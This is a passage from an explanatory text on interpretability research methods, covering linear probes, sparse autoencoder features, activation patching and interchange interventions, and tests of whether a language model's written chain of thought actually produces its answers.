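Lasri and colleagues made the test sharper by choosing a task that requires the property. In "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this reliably, it needs the number of "boy", despite the misleading plural "keys". BERT does well on such sentences, so it must use the subject's number, but this leaves open whether it uses the same directions as the probe.

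The researchers removed grammatical number from the noun at each of BERT's layers in turn, and then from the position of the missing verb. Removing it from the noun lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points at layer 3, 4 points at layer 8, and zero from layer 9 onwards. Removing it from the verb's position had almost no effect at layers 1 to 8, but lowered accuracy by 9 points at layer 9 and 33 at layer 11. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point at any layer after the initial word vectors. This is strong evidence that BERT used the directions the probes had found, and that number had passed from the noun to the verb's position by about layer 8.

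A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where removing that information made no difference. The model therefore used the information at some layers but not at others, and the probe's accuracy did not reflect this difference.

The probes could also read number from the verb's position by the middle layers, although removing it there had an effect only when done in later layers. The model may still have used the early copy, because later layers can replace it as long as the noun still carries its number.

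Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT stores number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Performance did not suffer when they removed the verb's directions from a noun or the noun's directions from the verb's position. A single probe trained on both kinds of word read number almost perfectly from either, but removing the directions it used had little effect at the verb's position. A probe can succeed by combining directions in a way that the model does not.

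### The parallel in brain research

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they began to decode what people were seeing from recordings of brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a decoder could use signals from the retina to tell a particular picture of a cat from a particular picture of a dog. This would not show that the retina sorts animals into kinds, because any two different images produce different patterns there.

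They recommend testing the decoder on pictures of other cats and dogs. Success would show that the activity distinguishes cats from dogs more generally, but not whether the distinction is based on the shape of the ears or the eyes. To find out, researchers could make artificial images that have only some of these features. They write that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

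A decoder's weights also don't reliably show which recording sites carry a signal. Suppose one site measures a signal plus noise, s + n, and another measures only the noise, n. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first to recover s exactly, so it gives the two sites weights of equal size even though the second contains no information about the signal.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in language models. It divided a model's activations into simpler features and compared the features a probe uses with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups changed the output substantially more often than removing the same number that only the probe used. Many of the features a probe uses may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

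Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every activation without noise and change any of them, so they have less reason to stop at decoding.

### Features that look like reasoning

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and using many features at once. Researchers then infer what each feature represents from the text that activates it.

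Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by picking out features that are more active on chains of thought than on ordinary text. But chains of thought also contain more of certain words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Let". A feature that detects "Wait" would therefore be more active on chains of thought even if it didn't represent any reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish features that represent reasoning from those that only detect such words.

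They studied 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts, across six open models. From each source they took 1,000 texts and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. They ranked features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. Cohen's d is the difference between a feature's average activation on reasoning text and on ordinary text, divided by the typical spread of its activations. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features separated the two kinds of text.

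Next, Ma and colleagues found the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Adding "Wait" to a recipe, for instance, does not turn it into reasoning. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Counting only large effects (d of at least 0.8), the range in the main configurations is 23% to 66%, so a few words are still enough to activate many of the features.

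The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed this test. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning that had activated the feature, keeping the meaning. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and reworded reasoning counted if it produced less than 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the study classed 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

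Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. They model the activations during reasoning as h = a·v₁ + b·g. The first term is a recurring cue, such as the word "Wait", along a single direction v₁. The second is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread over many other directions. With a common sparsity penalty of strength λ, the best code shrinks the amount along every direction by λ/2 and sets any amount smaller than λ/2 to zero.

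Suppose the cue has size 1, the varying part has the same total energy (the sum of the squared amounts) spread over 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.2. The cue shrinks to 0.8, so the code keeps 64% of its energy. The amounts along the other directions are typically about 0.1, so most of them become zero, and the code keeps only about 1% of the varying part's energy. Ma and colleagues present this simplified model as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

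The study argues convincingly that greater activity on reasoning text, the usual basis for selecting features, is not good evidence that a feature represents reasoning. The result of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because the definition of a genuine feature is strict and a determined search might find counterexamples for any single feature. A feature that responds to both the wording and the reasoning would also be rejected. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed features may exist, and that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features. The results concern only what individual features represent, so they do not show that the models cannot reason.

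They also steered one model with three features, adding each feature's direction to the activations while the model worked. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. They describe the results as minimal changes or losses in accuracy, but these two drops are not minimal. The drops show that such a large push along these directions can disrupt the model, but not what the features represent.

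### Patterns in random networks

An autoencoder can produce features that look meaningful even from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then applied a common automatic test of whether a feature is interpretable, in which another language model describes the feature from examples and uses the description to judge which marked words activated it.

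In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. This is probably because text has structure of its own. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

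The features did differ in that those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a good average score does not show that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, though they may. This is a particular problem for research on reasoning features, because a random network can supply a feature that detects a single word such as "Wait". A search for reasoning features would probably find some in a random network too.

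### Too many features to choose from

Searching thousands of features also turns up some that pass a test by chance. If none of the 16,384 features in an autoencoder had anything to do with reasoning, about 164 would still pass a test at the 1% significance level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 5%, each feature would then need a p-value below about 0.000003.

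Su and Zhang tested whether features of drone videos tracked how fast the drone was approaching or receding. Two features had p-values of 0.030 and 0.029, but neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even though the list of features was short.

Small samples make the problem much worse. If we assume that features are independent and their activations are roughly bell-shaped, the most extreme of 16,384 unrelated features would typically reach a d of about 1.3 by luck with 20 texts of each kind, but only about 0.18 with 1,000 of each. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the features that Ma and colleagues examined. They really were more active on the reasoning texts, but for a problematic reason.

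### Features change with the size of the dictionary

An autoencoder learns a list of features called its dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's length, and the features change with it, so the dictionary is not a fixed inventory of what the model contains. The titles of two 2025 papers describe this problem: *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose.

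The sparsity penalty helps to explain why dictionary size matters. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for the word "Wait" and another for mathematical text, with directions at right angles. When "Wait" appears in a proof, the autoencoder needs both features at strength 1, and the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A larger dictionary has room for a combined feature, "Wait in mathematical text", which can rebuild the same activations by itself at strength √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the combined feature because its penalty is lower.

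The combined feature would look much more specific to reasoning than either of the originals, even though the model had not changed. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some inputs. Ma and colleagues mention a case in which a feature for the word "short" displaces one for words that start with "s", so the broader feature fails to activate on "short". The number of "reasoning features" found in a model therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

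### Baselines for a statistical claim

The right baseline depends on what else could explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

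A control can also cast doubt on an apparent success. Truong tried to match checkpoints from different training runs that would respond similarly to a change in training. Fifteen internal measurements improved the matching by 16.1% over simple quantities such as the network's error. Truong then made a placebo by keeping the part of each measurement that the simple quantities could predict and shuffling the rest between runs. The placebo did at least as well as the real measurements in 30% of trials, so the extra information in the measurements may not have improved the matching.

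For a claim about reasoning features, the corresponding baselines are:

- ordinary text that contains the same cue words, and reasoning reworded to avoid them
- the same search on a copy of the model with random weights
- fresh texts that played no part in choosing the features, or a correction for every feature searched
- autoencoders of other sizes and from other training runs

Negative results need a baseline too. When Su and Zhang looked for the drone's motion in a network's activations, the best correlation on new data was 0.08. But their sample was so small that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. They confirmed this limit by adding artificial signals of known strength. Their result is therefore very weak evidence against the presence of a weaker signal.

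## What does changing a model's activations prove?

Changing a model's activations can show that its answer depends on them. But a change in the answer usually has several possible explanations, and an unchanged answer does not prove the activations were irrelevant. What an experiment proves depends on what the researchers replaced, what they put in its place and which answer they predicted.

### Ablation, patching and steering

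The layers of most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and MLPs (blocks of neurons), which process each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

In ablation, researchers remove a component or a piece of information and measure how much worse the model does. They can set activations to zero, replace them with an average, or remove all the directions that a linear probe can use to predict a property, as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech. But a component may never output zero in normal use, so the model might fail because its later layers received something unfamiliar, not because it needed the missing information.

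Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with activations from another real input. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component affects which location it gives. Hu and colleagues warn that results can vary with the choice of contrasting input and the measure of success.

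Steering changes a model's activations from h to h′ = h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the push. Successful steering shows that a push in that direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe read a concept accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

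### Interchange intervention

Interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests whether a model uses a specific algorithm. The researcher swaps the activations thought to carry one of the algorithm's variables and checks whether the model's answer changes to the one the algorithm would produce.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and carries 1 to the tens if the ones add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but insert the carry from 18 + 11, it gives 81. To test a network, we run it on both sums, copy the supposed carry activations from the 18 + 11 run (the source) into the 27 + 64 run (the base), and see whether it answers 81.

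Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Here is a small case with invented network answers:

| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Algorithm predicts | Network answers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 | yes |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0 → 1 | 39 | 39 | yes |
| 35 + 48 | 27 + 64 | 1 → 1 | 83 | 83 | yes |
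| 42 + 36 | 19 + 25 | 0 → 1 | 88 | 78 | no |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. The baseline is 25%, because both sums in the third row have the same carry, so that row would match even if none of the swaps had any effect.

A perfect score for every variable and every pair of inputs would make the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

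τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables. The effect of i on the network, translated by τ, must match the effect of ω(i) on the algorithm.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers have to find the right direction before they can swap it. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activations by trial and correction, until swapping along one of the new axes gives the predicted answers. If that axis is a vector v of length 1, the swap is

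h_new = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v

This changes the base activations only along v. Because DAS searches for directions that give the predicted answers, some of its success may come from the search itself.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppose two networks each have two components that copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, so that h₁ = h₂ = x. The first network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is at least 1, and the second answers "yes" only if the sum is 2. Without interventions, both answer "yes" when x is 1 and "no" when x is 0.

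| Experiment | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, nothing changed | yes | yes |
| x = 1, h₁ set to 0 | yes | no |
| x = 1, both set to 0 | no | no |
| x = 0, nothing changed | no | no |
| x = 0, h₁ set to 1 | yes | no |

With a threshold of 1, either path is sufficient for a "yes" and neither is necessary, so a researcher who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. With a threshold of 2, each path is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only patched single activations from the "yes" run into the "no" run would miss both. Researchers can distinguish the two networks by patching in both directions.

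Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in the brains of mice. While a mouse prepares a movement, activity in a motor area of both hemispheres predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Apparently, either hemisphere could keep the plan and restore it in the other, which the one-sided experiment alone could not have shown.

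Testing every combination of components to rule out such backups is rarely practical. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two components.

### Compensation

Both paths above were active from the start. A model can also have components that become more active only when something else is missing. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, and the amount of compensation varied between inputs.

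Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later head adds 2 only if the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1, because the later head then adds 2. If the researcher also holds the later head at its value from the normal run, the logit falls by the full 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model needs the first head, and the drop of 3 measures how much that head contributed in the normal run.

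An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits that receive signals from the region. Ablation in a language model resembles the sudden silencing because the rest of the network has not been trained to adjust to the change.

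### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ also contains x, but its weight is zero. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input.

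Now we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs have the values 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v. The patch adds the difference times v, which is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. The patch used information from h₁ to change the output through h₂, although the model itself doesn't connect the two.

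They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. That research found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

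Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much this reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

The MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. As a check, the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read.

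| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the gap | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on activations that normally cannot influence the answer, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without them. Replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. DAS could also find an effective direction in the MLP after the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the MLP learned.

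Makelov and colleagues found that a popular method of editing an MLP's weights to change a fact can work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact in those weights.

### The reply to the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information.

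They first object that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output, since 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. They find that patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so h₃ itself would count as an illusion.

This calculation leaves the second part at its shortened length, but a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling to that length changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes the check, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. But the misleading direction through h₁ and h₂ also passes the rescaled check, because its connected part points the same way, so we cannot tell from the toy network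 whether the check works. Wu and colleagues are still right that a genuine direction can have a disconnected part, so finding one is not enough to prove an illusion.

They also object that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. In their own work on another model, accuracies of around 85% are typical. They add that measuring an effect by how much the gap shrinks can exaggerate it. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so three that each removed half the gap would change the answer. That is a fair defence of the measure, but because the patch changed so few answers, few researchers would have mistaken this MLP direction for the model's main mechanism.

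The two groups agree on much of the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The remaining disagreement is partly about which descriptions of a network are natural. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real pathways that normally cancel each other out, and that the patch could disturb only one of them. They think this is unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in many MLPs.

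### Several explanations for one network

Even when a patch uses the model's normal pathways, more than one algorithm may fit the results. For example, "exclusive or" (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A model could compute it by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answering "yes" if only the first check succeeds. It could also check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer "yes" if either holds. The results of an intervention may fit both methods, even though their intermediate steps differ.

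Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with a network that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was small enough that they could list every possible explanation. They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found many that did so perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

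They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each in more than one place in the network. More test inputs could not have distinguished the algorithms, because XOR has only four possible inputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that, under the formal definition, agreement between an algorithm and a network on all matching interventions may not determine where the network represents each variable.

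Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the output could accept any explanation that works. But a claim that the network uses one method rather than another needs evidence that distinguishes them. The study used tiny networks, so its results don't show how many explanations would fit a large language model.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

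DAS allows only rotations when it translates activations into an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation, called an alignment map, can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs it, under these assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite
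- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer
- the network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

The result depends most on the second assumption. If every input has its own activations, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up the value that any variable should have. After a swap, the map can select whichever activations produce the predicted answer, so it performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

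Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested such maps on the Pythia family of open models, again using sentences with two names. The maps worked even on networks that could not do the task. With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. One Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. The method can learn the task itself, as powerful probes can.

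The first of two main replies is that the theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues make this point themselves. Their learned maps did well on new sentences that reused the names from training, but poorly when the names were different. Good results on new inputs are therefore some protection, provided that the inputs are new in a way that matters.

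The other reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues compare the problem to one raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under loose enough standards, almost any physical system counts as running any program. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that we should choose that class based on what we want the explanation for, especially prediction and generalisation.

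One of their examples shows why the choice matters. The task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. A second circuit checks only the first pair by itself, then works out the answer directly from all four objects. We can still infer whether the second pair matches from the values this circuit stores: if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. Under a permissive translation, the second circuit would therefore count as checking the second pair, even though it never performs that step. Testing for the step also requires strange interventions that rewire the circuit instead of just changing a value.

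Allowing only linear maps is a reasonable restriction. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear map. But small networks sometimes store variables non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a variable that the model stores.

### Linear maps can fail too

A linear map can also find something that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found a feature in a Pythia model that seemed to make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, as if "the woman" took "are" and "the man" took "is", though the model follows no such rule. The map had joined a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects to another that controls the verb. Like the direction through h₁ and h₂ in the toy network, it linked two things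 the model keeps separate, but here neither direction had to be disconnected or dormant in normal use.

No researcher would propose that grammatical rule, but researchers had proposed the carry in addition as a real variable, and the same thing happened with it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. Searching with rotations had not turned up its carry, but searching with the more flexible map turned up a direction, within a plane of activations, that seemed to work.

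To see how it worked, the researchers moved activations to points all over this plane and recorded the answers. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other. By contrast, the model does use whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

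When they removed the plane, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. About 45% of sums with random digits involve a carry in the ones column, so many answers should have been wrong if the model depended on this plane to carry. The researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated. But the same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no account of carrying predicts. The swap was enough to produce the predicted answers, but the model does not appear to need the plane for addition. It may still compute a carry elsewhere.

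### From what matters to what it computes

As with the triangle, finding out what a component computes, and not just that it matters, requires a test in which rival accounts predict different answers. Suppose that we swap some activations from 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64:

| What the activations carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The carry | 81 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 21 |
| The whole answer | 29 |
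| Nothing relevant | 91 |

If the source were 20 + 61 instead, the first three accounts would all predict 81, so the experiment could not distinguish them. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed just by returning the source's answer.

Further tests can narrow the alternatives. Researchers should test both inserting a carry where there was none and removing one, because success in only one direction may reflect a backup path or a need for other components. The effect should also be selective, changing the tens digit but not the ones digit.

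Besides random directions and networks with random weights, a good control is to run the same search for a variable that is irrelevant to the model's task. If the search succeeds just as well for a nonsensical rule about gender and verbs, its success with the carry is weak evidence that the model uses the carry. The final test should use inputs that differ from those in the search in ways that would expose memorisation, such as new names or new combinations of digits.

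Predictions about intermediate values are especially useful, because an interchange test usually checks only the final answer. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which later quantities should change, how, and which should stay the same. After the swap into 27 + 64, for instance, any later representation of the tens digit should change from 9 to 8.

Makelov and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their residual-stream direction for name order. The heads known to send the signal did write to this direction. It was also close to the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (identical directions give 1, and random ones typically give about 0.03). DAS had found the direction by optimising only the model's final preference between the two names, so its agreement with the heads before and after it is good evidence that it was part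 of the model's normal computation.

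## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model that writes a chain of thought before its answer might have given the same answer without it. Researchers test this by changing the written steps, much as they change activations, and checking whether the answer changes. Even if the answer changes, the steps may not affect it in the way a reader would assume.

### Direct and indirect effects

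A prompt can affect the model's answer through the reasoning trace or directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers. To separate these effects, researchers can combine one prompt with the trace the model wrote for another prompt.

Suppose one prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 6 cm and 8 cm (correct answer 24 cm), and another asks the same about a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm (30 cm). We count how often a model answers 30 for each combination. The numbers here are invented.

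| Legs in the prompt | Legs in the trace | Answers of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 0% |
| 5 and 12 | 6 and 8 | 30% |
| 6 and 8 | 5 and 12 | 60% |
| 5 and 12 | 5 and 12 | 100% |

Switching to the second triangle has a total effect of 100 − 0 = 100 percentage points. Changing the prompt but keeping the trace has a direct effect of 30 − 0 = 30 points. Keeping the prompt but changing the trace to the one the new prompt would have produced has an indirect effect of 60 − 0 = 60 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 90 points because the other 10 appear only when the prompt and the trace change together.

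This model relies more on its trace than on the direct path. But the calculation treats the trace as a single block, so it doesn't show which steps matter. Zaman and Srivastava apply a similar analysis to hints in the prompt.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that later studies use. The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion weights, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question.

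In the truncation test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the answer was already the same as after the full trace, the missing sentences had not determined it. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the trace.

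| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its written reasoning for many algebra questions but hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the written reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its written reasoning.

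Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the trace might help for reasons unrelated to its content. Extra tokens give a model extra computation, but replacing the trace with a string of dots did not improve accuracy. The exact wording might also contain a hidden code, but accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the trace. These results count against both explanations for that model, but not for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study in which dots worked in place of readable steps.

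The format of the answer can distort such tests. Lanham and colleagues' model almost always stated its answer near the end of the trace, and a model that simply copies that line will seem to depend on its reasoning, however it reached the line. They therefore reworded only the opening part of each trace and let the model write the rest. Multiple choice can instead hide the effect of a mistake. In one example, a mistake changed the calculated answer from 7.2% to 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. If it had chosen the nearest option, 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had carried through the calculation.

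Cutting a trace has one advantage over editing it. *LIFT* (2025) scores the importance of step i by comparing the log probability of the answer a with and without the rest of the trace:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 after the first two steps, the score for step 3 is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. This score measures the combined effect of step 3 and all later steps. Cutting the trace short avoids inserting an unnatural or inconsistent step, which could affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the step's content.

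### Removing a step from the model's weights

A model may still recall a fact when answering, even after that fact is deleted from its trace. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's weights. They trained a model to be less likely to generate one step of its own trace, a process called unlearning, and then asked it to answer without writing a trace. They counted the trace as faithful if unlearning any single step changed the answer.

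They tested four small open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Between 22% and 71% of traces passed, depending on the model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake did. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, for example, the figures were 44% and 18%.

After unlearning, the models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and on average they kept the same answers to 94.8% to 99.5% of other questions from the same set. This suggests that unlearning did not simply damage the models. Some traces could still pass by accident, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If each of five steps had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 14% of traces would pass, which is too low to explain most of the results.

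A trace can fail because the unlearning did not work, because the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or because the trace was unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound.

A more basic limit is that the model answers without a trace, so the test examines only the direct path from prompt to answer. A pass suggests that the step describes knowledge the model relies on, not that writing the step helped produce the answer. Tutek and colleagues also had to restrict the test to questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, which are probably the ones where the trace mattered least.

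### The commitment boundary

Newer reasoning models often write hundreds of sentences, so researchers can look for the point where the answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut off the reasoning after every sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and measured the model's confidence in the answer it then gave.

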